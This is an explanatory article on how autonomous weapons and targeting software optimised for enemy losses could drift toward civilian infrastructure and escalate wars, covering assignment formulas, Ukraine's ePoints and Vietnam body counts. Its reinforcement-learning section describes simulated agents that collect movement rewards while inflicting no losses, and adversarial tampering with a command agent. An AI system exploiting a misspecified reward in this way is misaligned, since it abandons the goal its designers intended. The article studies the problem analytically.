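# Unintended escalation between rival autonomous weapons that are optimised for enemy losses

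## Attrition, autonomous targeting and escalation: the background

Unintended escalation is the growth of a war beyond what the commanders on either side wanted. Wars have escalated in this way throughout recorded history. Software that selects targets adds a new way for this to happen, when two opposing armies each use a program to find the strikes that would inflict the greatest losses on the enemy, and each program's choices change what the other selects next.

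Two neighbouring states are fighting over a strip of border land. Both governments want to keep the war inside the strip, and both armies have orders to wear each other down there. The northern army uses a program that ranks possible strikes by the losses each would cause, and officers approve strikes from the top of the list. The southern army launches drones that search an area and attack whatever matches the categories in their software. At dawn the northern list consists of armoured vehicles. By nine o'clock a repair yard 30 kilometres behind the strip is at the top, because one strike on it would keep dozens of damaged vehicles out of the war. An officer approves the strike. The southern army responds with more drones and, since few vehicles are left in the strip, a wider search area. The drones find a fuel depot, which is one of their categories, and burn it, along with the fuel for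 a city's ambulances. The northern program now gives its highest score to an electrical substation that powers the southern railway and a hospital. By nightfall, without breaking any of their own written rules, both armies have hit power and fuel sites far outside the strip, which neither command intended.

### Attrition

Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying its people and equipment faster than it can replace them. An army that loses 100 vehicles a month and receives 120 is growing. If it receives only 60, it shrinks by 40 vehicles a month and will eventually run out. A force that fights by attrition can therefore make progress either by destroying more at the front or by slowing the supply of replacements, which depends on workshops, railways, fuel stores and the electricity grid.

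A commander ordered to hold a ridge can see whether the army still has it, and while it does, further strikes may add very little. Attrition has no such stopping point short of the enemy's collapse or a ceasefire, because destroying one more vehicle always counts as progress. It is also only a means, which governments use because they expect that destroying the other army will get them what they are fighting for, such as a border or a concession. In the example, both governments wanted the strip, but neither side's software included it in its calculations.

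### Who selects the target

The two armies in the example use different kinds of machine. The southern drones are autonomous weapons, which means that once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. The American military's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses almost the same wording. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, explains that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where the strike will come. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a landmine, which is triggered by its victim's weight, arguably qualifies. Unlike a mine, which stays where it was laid, a drone with a camera and a trained image classifier can move around in search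 of targets.

The northern program is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. The best-known reported examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which journalists at +972 Magazine and the Guardian described as generating and ranking targets for approval. The Israeli military disputes this description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Other decision-support systems are less directly involved in strikes. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces* describes a headquarters system, still in testing, that analyses battlefield data and predicts Russian manoeuvres.

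Military writers describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking targets. A human in the loop must approve each strike before it happens. A human on the loop can only stop strikes that the machine would otherwise carry out without approval. Some warships have automatic guns that work in the second way against incoming missiles, because there is no time to ask for permission.

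A distracted or overloaded officer delays an attack in the first arrangement but lets it go ahead in the second. Being on the loop also helps only if the officer has time to step in. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian firm that makes AI-guided drones, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. He sells these drones, and his figure for machines leaves out their flight time, so the real gap is narrower. Many drones could still be launched before a duty officer reached a general.

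### Escalation and thresholds

A conflict escalates when it grows in severity or scale. One side may launch more strikes per day, or it may attack new kinds of target or new places. Governments usually find new targets and places more alarming than extra strikes, because attacking them can cross a threshold. A threshold is a limit whose crossing at least one side regards as a change in the kind of war being fought. The first strike on a capital city and the first use of a nuclear weapon are obvious examples of crossing one.

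Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave the idea of escalation its most famous form in *On Escalation* (1965). He described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis mostly for show up to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything they have, and marked six thresholds at which the conflict changes in character. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor. It is a helpful one, but it assumes that a leader knows which rung he is on and that the enemy counts the rungs the same way. Real opponents often set their thresholds in different places and do not tell each other where. A program that ranks strikes by expected losses has no thresholds unless someone builds them in, so it compares a substation with a fuel truck only by the losses it expects from striking each.

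Strategists sort escalation by what the side that crossed the threshold had in mind.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a crossing that its authors understood and wanted, or at least accepted. In February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. Its leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war, and they gambled on starving Britain out first.
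- **Inadvertent escalation** happens when one side crosses the other's threshold by a deliberate act that it did not expect to cross it. In October 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The advance was fully intended. Washington did not expect China to enter the war in force over it, and China did.
- **Accidental escalation** starts from an act that nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a misidentified target. In August 1940 German bomber crews who had lost their way dropped bombs on London, which Hitler had placed off limits. British aircraft raided Berlin the following night, and within two weeks the German air force had turned on London in strength. Historians still argue over how much the Berlin raids had to do with that.

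This scheme is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it assumes that somebody either meant a given strike or did not. The northern officer meant to hit the repair yard and misjudged how the other side would take it, which is plainly inadvertent escalation. The southern commander meant to launch drones with fuel on their list of target categories, but never chose that depot and may not have known it existed. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes this point about a real attack, writing that the operators selected a target category, not a victim. If the southern drone attacked real fuel stores, the case seems closer to inadvertent escalation, since the launch and the category were both deliberate. If it had mistaken a row of water tanks for fuel, the escalation would be accidental. The army that was attacked can rarely tell these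 cases apart and has to guess what the other side intended.

### What armies use in late 2026

Most public knowledge of these weapons in combat comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where radio jamming has driven much of the move to autonomy. Both armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. Others carry software that can finish the flight without an operator.

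This second remedy is called terminal guidance, or last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times reports that both sides now use it routinely. NPR watched a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and picked out a target, a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and the onboard computer, running a neural network trained on combat footage, steered the drone to the car. On this model the computer steers for roughly the last 500 metres. The manufacturer, Azhnyuk's firm The Fourth Law, says that its guidance module costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times. Those figures come from the seller, but the price alone helps explain why the technique has spread.

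A drone like this is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person in the loop chose the car. But if jamming then cuts the link, nobody is on the loop for the remaining seconds, and a pilot who realises that the vehicle is an ambulance cannot call the drone back.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's September 2026 statement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting number. It also described a trial of seven companies' guidance systems. To pass, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, in two attempts out of three. Six systems passed, and the ministry recommended them for purchase. The ministry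 aims to put such technology on every Ukrainian drone at the front, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*.

The step from terminal guidance to a weapon that finds its own target can be small, because the airframe, camera and computer may be identical and only the software different. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an intermediate arrangement in which the operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone searches for the target itself if contact fails there. Russia has probably gone further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication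 parts that an operator would need to control one, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The missing parts are good evidence that nobody was steering, while CSIS infers how the drone chose what to hit from its behaviour in the field. In July 2026 a Russian drone without an operator link killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

These weapons may not work well. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, says that technology for flying drones with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. The expert UNN interviewed warns that on a long independent flight, such as one of 200 kilometres, a system error could turn a drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians. An army can still field a weapon that works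 badly, and if that weapon misidentifies a target, it can set off an accidental escalation.

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, disclosed a test that reportedly took place about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human involvement in the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that at least two soldiers were killed and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the account is true, this may be the first time that autonomous weapons killed people in combat.

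The only source for the killings is one man in the drone business. Kyiv has not confirmed his account, and Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system that selects and engages targets without human involvement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the killings as established fact, while Small Wars Journal uses "reportedly", which seems right. Confirmation may never come, because a drone that has cut its link sends back no video and may leave no operator's log.

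The same difficulty affects nearly every individual strike. The ministry in Kyiv says that a human still decides to attack. This is credible for the terminal guidance that NPR saw, but an outsider cannot check it for any particular explosion. The Turkish broadcaster A News notes in an explainer on autonomous weapons that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack. Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia case only because the computer in the wreckage was unencrypted and they could read what its makers had trained it to attack. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules.

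### The steps of the process

The border-war example runs through four steps.

1. An army gives its software an objective function, a numerical score for the software to make as large as possible, and builds that score out of enemy losses.
2. The best-scoring strikes move away from the front and towards whatever keeps the enemy's army supplied. Some of this is dual-use, meaning that it serves civilians as well as the armed forces. The target set, everything the force is prepared to strike at that moment, has changed without anyone ordering it to. The name for such a change is target drift.
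3. Some of those strikes cross a threshold of the other side, whose own system answers with more strikes, or strikes of a new kind, and the first system takes the resulting situation as its next input.
4. The commanders notice too late, or they notice in time and cannot stop it.

No public case shows all four together. Even if Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is entirely accurate, the test is evidence only about whether a machine can select and kill people unaided. No published account suggests that a Russian system responded to it.

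## How enemy losses become a machine's objective

A program that ranks strikes needs a numerical value for every target, which an order to wear the enemy down does not provide. Somebody has to decide how many fuel trucks equal a tank, and whether a dead soldier counts for more than a damaged gun. Operations researchers, the mathematicians who work out how best to use limited resources, enter these values into a formula that a computer uses to assign the available weapons. Military laboratories train programs in simulated battles and reward them for each enemy unit they destroy. Ukraine uses a score to influence people rather than machines, by awarding points to its own drone units.

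### Dividing weapons among targets

Researchers have studied the weapon-target assignment problem since the 1950s. An army has a stock of weapons and a list of targets, and wants to know how many weapons to send at each. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives this version for a stock of identical weapons:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(1-p_i)^{x_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le D$$

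Here $a_i$ is the value of target $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that a single weapon destroys it, $x_i$ is the number of weapons the army sends at it, and $D$ is the number in stock. A target survives one weapon with probability $1-p_i$, and survives all of them with probability $(1-p_i)^{x_i}$ if each weapon hits or misses independently. Multiplying that probability by the target's value gives its expected surviving value. The computer adds this up over all the targets and searches for the division of weapons that makes the sum smallest. The total value on the list is fixed, so minimising the expected surviving value is the same as maximising expected losses. If the army has several types of weapon, $p$ depends on both the weapon and the target, and a target's chance of survival is the product of $1-p$ over every weapon fired at it.

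Suppose the list has two targets, A worth 10 and B worth 6, and the army has three weapons that each destroy their target half the time. The first weapon is worth 5 if it goes to A and 3 if it goes to B, so it goes to A. A second weapon at A would add only 2.5, because half the time the first has already destroyed A. At B it would add 3. The second weapon therefore goes to the less valuable target. For the third, the choice is between 2.5 at A and 1.5 at B, so it goes to A. Working out every possible division confirms the result:

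| Weapons at A | Weapons at B | Value expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 |

Each further weapon at the same target adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. An army with plenty of weapons will therefore attack less valuable targets too. If a target C, worth 4, is added to the example, the program leaves it alone when the army has three weapons, because a strike on C gains only 2. A fourth weapon goes to C, since another shot at B would gain 1.5 and another at A 1.25. The program attacks C because the army has one more weapon, even though C is no more valuable and the orders are the same.

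This process can stop if the formula subtracts the cost of weapons, as in some versions Norkin describes. If each weapon in the two-target example costs 2 on the same scale as the targets, the program fires three and stops, because a fourth would gain only 1.5. If the cost falls to 1, it fires five. Cheap drones therefore make the program accept strikes it would previously have rejected, as well as lowering the price of attacking an army's existing targets.

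Norkin also includes a constraint for targets that the army must destroy with near certainty. If a planner required a 95 per cent chance of destroying A, that would take five weapons, since four would leave it a 6 per cent chance of surviving. All five would go to A even if using some of them elsewhere would gain more.

The maximum marginal return method repeatedly chooses the shot that adds the most to expected enemy losses. It always finds the best assignment when the weapons are identical, but may not when they differ. No known method solves every large case quickly, so practical systems usually use a good approximation.

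*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a network of autonomous agents with no central command post. The team, from Adelaide University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, has so far tested this in simulations. Each agent sees only some of the targets and knows only its own weapons. It calculates how much value its own shot would remove and bids that amount. The agents pass bids to their neighbours, settle conflicts, and repeat until they agree. The only information they all share from the start is a list of targets with a value for each, so any of the commander's priorities not reflected in those values has no effect on the bidding.

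The values in the formula need not represent enemy losses. Norkin is mainly interested in defence, where the targets are aircraft and missiles heading for a site such as a power station. The formula optimises for attrition when a planner sets $a_i$ to whatever the enemy army would lose. Mammadov and colleagues argue that better assignment makes strikes more precise, reduces collateral damage and helps prevent inadvertent escalation. Their objective function does little to support this, since it includes only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons, with no term for harm to civilians.

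### Rewarding kills in simulated battles

Someone has to supply the hit probabilities for the assignment formula. In reinforcement learning, a program instead plays through thousands or millions of simulated battles and gradually learns, by trial and error, to favour the actions that earn the most reward. The designer decides what earns reward.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory trained such a program on a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The program commanded a Blue force of tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft. It could order each group to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas of the map.

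On one map, Blue earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a dry riverbed and lost 10 for each that retreated. It also earned 10 for each Red unit it destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. On a second map, modelled on an army training area in California, the researchers kept the rewards for destruction and dropped those for terrain. They say they wanted Blue to defend and concentrate on maximising Red's losses, and they scripted Red to seek out and destroy Blue.

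The reward on the second map counts only attrition. If Blue destroys 20 units and loses 20, it scores zero, the same as if there had been no battle. If it destroys 30 and loses 29, it scores 10, which is better than keeping its whole force and destroying nothing. A human commander would see large differences between these outcomes.

This was a research simulation, and nobody has fielded the program. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an enemy could defeat it by tampering with the information it received, and they found that small changes were enough.

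The US Army Cyber Institute at West Point has a newer prototype with a similar reward. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning aid meant to suggest a course of action to a small unit's leader within six hours. In the trial, a squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to attack and destroy a squad of the same size near a mock village. The squad gained 5 points for wiping out the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and lost 5 points if it was wiped out itself and 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. A squad that killed all ten enemies and lost nine of its own would finish about 5 points ahead, leaving aside much smaller rewards for movement.

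After nearly four hours of training, the squad was averaging 7.75 points per battle without killing or losing anyone. Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on mediocre routes and never discovering better ones. The small rewards for approaching the enemy may also have contributed. Each decision that brought the squad closer earned 0.002 points, and a battle could last 5,000 steps. If the squad made such a decision at every step, it would collect 10 points without firing a shot, slightly more than the 9.5 for killing all ten enemies without loss. Even stepping forwards and backwards would gain points overall, since a backward step lost only 0.0008.

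Corbett tried four variations on the original training set-up, all of which kept the movement reward. Only the variation without rewards for individual deaths produced any enemy kills. It averaged one enemy kill and half a friendly loss per battle, with an average reward of 2.04. Another variation scored 8.66 without killing anyone. The highest-scoring programs inflicted no enemy losses, although Corbett had designed the score to track them.

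This is weak evidence about what a better-funded project could do. Corbett used a single desktop computer, to match what a small unit might have, and expects better results from giving the program the leader's own plan as a starting point. But the work does show how hard it can be to specify even a simple aim, such as "destroy that squad", so that a learning program pursues it as intended.

Other researchers also reward goals besides destroying enemy units. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay* (Black and Darken, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a simple wargame in which a side earns 24 points for each phase it controls a city and 100 for destroying a full-strength unit. Holding a city for five phases earns 120 points, more than destroying a unit, so the program can gain by staying where it is.

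In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), the reward again combines kills, losses and urban ground, and it shrinks as the force loses strength, so a victory with heavy losses earns less. *BVR Sim* (2026), a training environment for simulated air combat, offers several rewards, including ones for missile results, survival and safe altitude. A researcher can switch off any of them by setting its weight to zero. A designer therefore chooses whether a program pursues only attrition, since reinforcement learning does not require it.

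### Ukraine's points for kills

The best-documented case of an army using a numerical score for enemy losses in a real war is Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, which scores human soldiers rather than machines. It awards points to military units for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers and for hitting Russian equipment. The units exchange the points for more weapons.

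A unit makes a claim by uploading its footage to DELTA, the Ukrainian armed forces' battlefield software. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a reprinted Washington Post report, describes a claim from April 2026. The attack drone's camera filmed a Russian soldier throwing up his hands and running, until the picture cut out. A surveillance drone then filmed his body. Each claim needs at least two such videos. Analysts in an office in Kyiv check the footage and decide whether the unit hit the target or destroyed it, because destroying it earns more.

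A unit can use the points to order equipment from Brave1 Market, a government website that resembles an online shop, and the defence ministry pays the manufacturer. The ministry says units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the first year (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). More than 400 units received around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems.

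The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* gave some of the point values as of July 2025. A multiple rocket launcher earned up to 50 points, a destroyed tank 40 and a damaged one 20. The reward for killing a soldier had recently risen from 2 points to 6, and it doubled to 12 that September. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reported in November that a drone operator was worth 25 points, and that a captured soldier was worth 120 because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. The Ukrainian cabinet agrees the values, and the government now keeps them secret.

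These changes considerably raised the reward for killing a soldier relative to destroying a tank. At 2 points per soldier, a unit had to kill 20 soldiers to earn as much as it would for one tank. At 6 points it had to kill seven, and at 12 only four, assuming that a tank stayed at 40 points.

Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that battlefield conditions had made the change necessary. Ukrainian drones were destroying Russian equipment so quickly that Russia pulled it as far back from the front as it could and relied more on small groups of infantry slipping through the lines. In the assignment formula, this meant a lower chance of hitting a tank. If one sortie in five destroys a tank worth 40 points, hunting tanks earns an average of 8 points a sortie, but the average falls to 0.8 if one in 50 succeeds. Under the old values,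 crews would have had little reason to go after the soldiers who had become the main threat.

The shift also matched the government's wider strategy of attrition. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister, later became defence minister. In January 2026 he said that Ukraine aimed to "kill 50,000 Russians per month", as The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) reports. The same month, President Volodymyr Zelensky called losses of about 50,000 a month the "optimal level", because they would exceed the reinforcements that Russia could send.

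Officials have kept adjusting the scheme since then. In *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced rewards for snipers, army aircraft and mobile groups that shoot down drones, along with a multiplier for inventive uses of unmanned systems. In April 2026 the ministry set the reward for killing a drone operator at twice the reward for killing an infantryman. On 4 December it began awarding five times as many points for hitting Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones as for hitting the usual propeller-driven type. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones* quotes the ministry as hoping this will encourage units to use fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets.

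The ministry planned to multiply points by a factor that depended on the range of the strike, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026), since one of its goals for the year was to cut off Russian supplies. Destroying a truck deep in the rear could then earn more points than destroying an identical truck at the front.

#### Whether the points work

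Fedorov says that raising the reward for infantry "paid off". Ukrainian officials counted 18,000 Russians killed or wounded under the scheme in September 2025, and more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. But DroneXL (2025) reports that the number of drone units taking part also rose, from 95 in August 2025 to 400 by that autumn. Russia was also sending more men forward on foot, where drones could reach them. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much of the increase in casualties came from the points and how much came from having more drones and more exposed targets.

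The losses are uncertain. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, points out in the Post's report that the Ukrainian reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to the front. This is a serious gap for a strategy of attrition, because a soldier who comes back after three months is not a permanent loss.

Even on Kyiv's own figures, the scheme has not reached its goal. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) cites the defence ministry's total of more than 320,000 Russians killed or seriously injured in drone strikes from January to mid-November, or about 30,000 a month. Recorded hits rose much faster over the same period, from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. A hit means only that the drone struck its target, so hits can rise sharply without a proportionate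 rise in Russian losses.

Supporters have a good argument that does not depend on the totals. As Laichter explains, Kyiv can raise the reward for eliminating a particular threat, while units choose the equipment that suits their crews and part of the front. Equipment also goes to units that have shown they can use it. The reward for prisoners is perhaps the best example of a score matching what the command wants, because killing a soldier who might have surrendered earns a unit 108 fewer points than capturing him.

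Because points depend on evidence, a unit that destroys a gun in fog, or without a second drone overhead to film the result, may get nothing for it. There is also nothing to film when a unit keeps its stretch of the front so quiet that the Russians attack somewhere else. The ministry has extended the scheme to reconnaissance and logistics, and ordinary supplies continue alongside it. Both reduce this problem, but the scheme still centres on verified strikes.

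Units can also game the rule. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and heard mixed opinions. Some soldiers praised the extra drones and the boost to morale, but one, who gave his name as Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and sometimes attacked vehicles that were already disabled. The assignment formula gives no value to a second shot at a wreck, but under a points table a unit can earn points for one if the analysts fail to recognise the wreck.

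Successful strikes also earn a unit more drones for further strikes. The Independent quotes Fedorov as saying, "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry." He called this a self-reinforcing cycle. It continues only if the unit earns more drones than it uses up and the government can fund them. The cycle operates within one army and does not depend on any change in Russian behaviour.

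### The body count in Vietnam

From 1965 the US commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, sought what planners called the crossover point, where his forces would kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas could replace them. Zelensky's figure of 50,000 a month rests on the same idea. The war in Vietnam had no continuous front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the number of enemy dead became one of the main measures of progress.

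The body count was a poor measure because officers knew that high counts helped their careers, and units in the jungle often had to estimate. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, about six in ten said that units often inflated the count. Worse, in a guerrilla war, units could easily count a dead civilian as an enemy soldier. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but captured fewer than 800 weapons. An internal army inquiry later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

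Ukraine's use of video makes enemy losses much harder to invent, and most of its targets are uniformed soldiers and military vehicles near a recognisable front. In those respects ePoints is a much better count than the American one in Vietnam, but even an accurate count can be a poor guide to victory. If every American report had been true, Hanoi's willingness to keep sending men would still have been the deciding factor. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes a similar point about the present war, telling the Post that "just killing Russian infantry" will not be enough to win it.

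### From scoring soldiers to training machines

ePoints scores people. It rewards human crews, and human officials rewrite the values when the war changes. No public evidence shows that any fielded autonomous weapon uses the point values as its objective function, or that anyone has trained such a weapon to earn points.

Units upload their strike videos to DELTA, which also supplies most of the images in Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI. Averre puts the platform's archive at about five million labelled images of tanks, artillery, infantry and other targets. Some of these probably come from clips that crews submitted for points. An Avengers detection system already in use analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five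 million frames*.

Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs data in August 2026, and Denmark in November. A defence source said Britain was considering using the data for target identification and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

Training of this kind teaches a model what a tank looks like, but not that a tank is worth 40 points or that a soldier is worth more this year than last. The points may still influence the model indirectly. Crews have a reason to film targets that earn points, so high-scoring types of target may be over-represented in the archive, and a model usually recognises best what appears most often in its training data.

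To turn the scheme into a machine's objective function, a developer would have to join the two parts. The software would identify everything in view, multiply the value of each object by the chance of destroying it, and pick the largest result. This is the same assignment formula, with a list of targets that comes from a camera. Joining the parts would take little code, but neither the ministry's announcements nor the reporting on Avengers Labs describes anybody doing it.

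## How optimisation can pull civilian infrastructure into the target set

If a developer did combine a score for enemy losses with software that finds its own targets, the targets could change without anyone changing the score (target drift). A program that selected tanks in March could select power stations in June because the enemy had learned to protect its tanks.

### Why the best-scoring target changes

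If an objective function has no term for civilian harm, a strike that blacks out a hospital scores the same as one that doesn't, provided both inflict equal losses on the enemy army. Designers who care a great deal about hospitals may still omit the term, because they may have tested the software only on columns of vehicles in open country, where civilian harm wasn't an issue.

Military targets become less rewarding as a war goes on. An army under attack spreads out its vehicles, so that one hit destroys one truck instead of three. It digs shelters and welds cages onto tanks, so that fewer hits destroy anything. It also sets out decoys. If half the tanks in view are fake and the attacker cannot tell which, each weapon destroys half as much on average. Pulling tanks back from the front, as Russia has, also makes them harder to hit. These measures add to the diminishing returns from sending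 more weapons at the same target.

A substation cannot be dispersed or withdrawn like troops, and its location is visible in satellite images. Its operators can build concrete walls around the transformers and station air defences nearby, but a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. The army may need the substation's power for electric trains, repair shops and fuel pumps. According to an article on enemy logistics in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, attacks on logistics weaken forces indirectly, by denying them the supplies they need to keep resisting. It cites the American bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, as an example. Commanders have long known this strategy, and software optimised for enemy losses could arrive at it by calculation.

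Optimisation can pull civilian infrastructure into the target set only if the score gives credit for indirect losses. A program that counts only the losses filmed by a drone's camera would give no credit for destroying a substation. The infrastructure must also be on the program's list of possible targets, which rules it out if the list contains only vehicles, and the program needs some estimate of how the enemy's losses depend on power, fuel or transport. Planning software with a map of the enemy's supply network is therefore much more likely to start selecting civilian infrastructure than a drone with a tank classifier.

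### A worked example

Suppose a planning program compares two possible strikes (all numbers are invented). The first, on a group of vehicles worth 10 points, succeeds with probability $p$, so it scores $10p$. The second, on a substation, scores 4 because trains and workshops would lose power. It would also cause 20 units of civilian harm, which the score leaves out.

At first $p$ is 0.6, so the vehicles score 6, the substation scores 4, and the program selects the vehicles. The enemy then disperses and digs in, and $p$ falls to 0.3. The vehicles now score 3, so the program selects the substation, as it would for any $p$ below 0.4. Neither the objective nor the substation's score has changed. If the army had tested the program a thousand times at $p = 0.6$, the program would have selected the vehicles every time, and the testers might have concluded that it did not target infrastructure.

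The designers could respond by subtracting 0.1 points for each unit of civilian harm. This cuts the substation's score from 4 to 2, so the vehicles rank first again at $p = 0.3$. But if $p$ falls below 0.2, the substation ranks above them again.

| Chance of destroying the vehicles | Vehicles' score | Selected with no penalty | Selected with a penalty of 0.1 | Selected if substations are prohibited |
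|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | Substation scores 4: vehicles | Substation scores 2: vehicles | Vehicles |
| 0.3 | 3 | Substation scores 4: substation | Substation scores 2: vehicles | Vehicles |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | Substation scores 4: substation | Substation scores 2: substation | Vehicles |

With a penalty of $\lambda$ points per unit of harm, the program selects the vehicles as long as

$$10p > 4 - 20\lambda, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.4 - 2\lambda.$$

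A penalty of 0.2 reduces the substation's score to zero, so the vehicles score higher at any $p$ above zero. In this example, a large enough penalty works as well as a prohibition. But the right size depends on the target. If another substation did the same civilian harm but was worth 12 points, the penalty would have to be 0.6. The designers must choose the penalty before they know which targets will become valuable during the war.

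They also need a good estimate of the harm. Suppose the program counts the homes that would lose power but misses the water pumps and the hospital, so it records 8 units of harm instead of 20. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the substation then scores 3.2, which is more than the vehicles score at $p = 0.3$. The program therefore selects the substation, which the penalty was meant to exclude, even though it applies the penalty correctly.

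A hard prohibition removes the substation from the list before the program calculates anything. It holds at any value of $p$ and for any military gain, but only if the software recognises the object as a substation. Suppose a region has 100 substations, all off limits, and the software wrongly labels two of them as military radar sites worth 4 points each. At $p = 0.6$ nobody notices, because the vehicles score higher. At $p = 0.3$ the two mislabelled substations become the first two strikes the software proposes, even though it labelled 98 per cent of the substations correctly.

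*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of error mathematically. In its example, a program controls two switches at a railway junction, which allow four settings. The program gives three settings the same values as its human supervisors do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Because it chooses the setting with the highest value, it causes the crash even though it is right about the other three. The paper shows only that such an error can exist and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Most labelling mistakes would be harmless, since few would make an object look valuable, but a list of targets ranked by value puts those few near the top.

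Prohibitions also have a military disadvantage. If substations are always off limits, the enemy can gain some protection by putting a headquarters next to one or drawing power for its radar from one. Commanders therefore have a reason to prefer penalties, or exceptions that an officer can approve.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The body count in Vietnam is a familiar military case.

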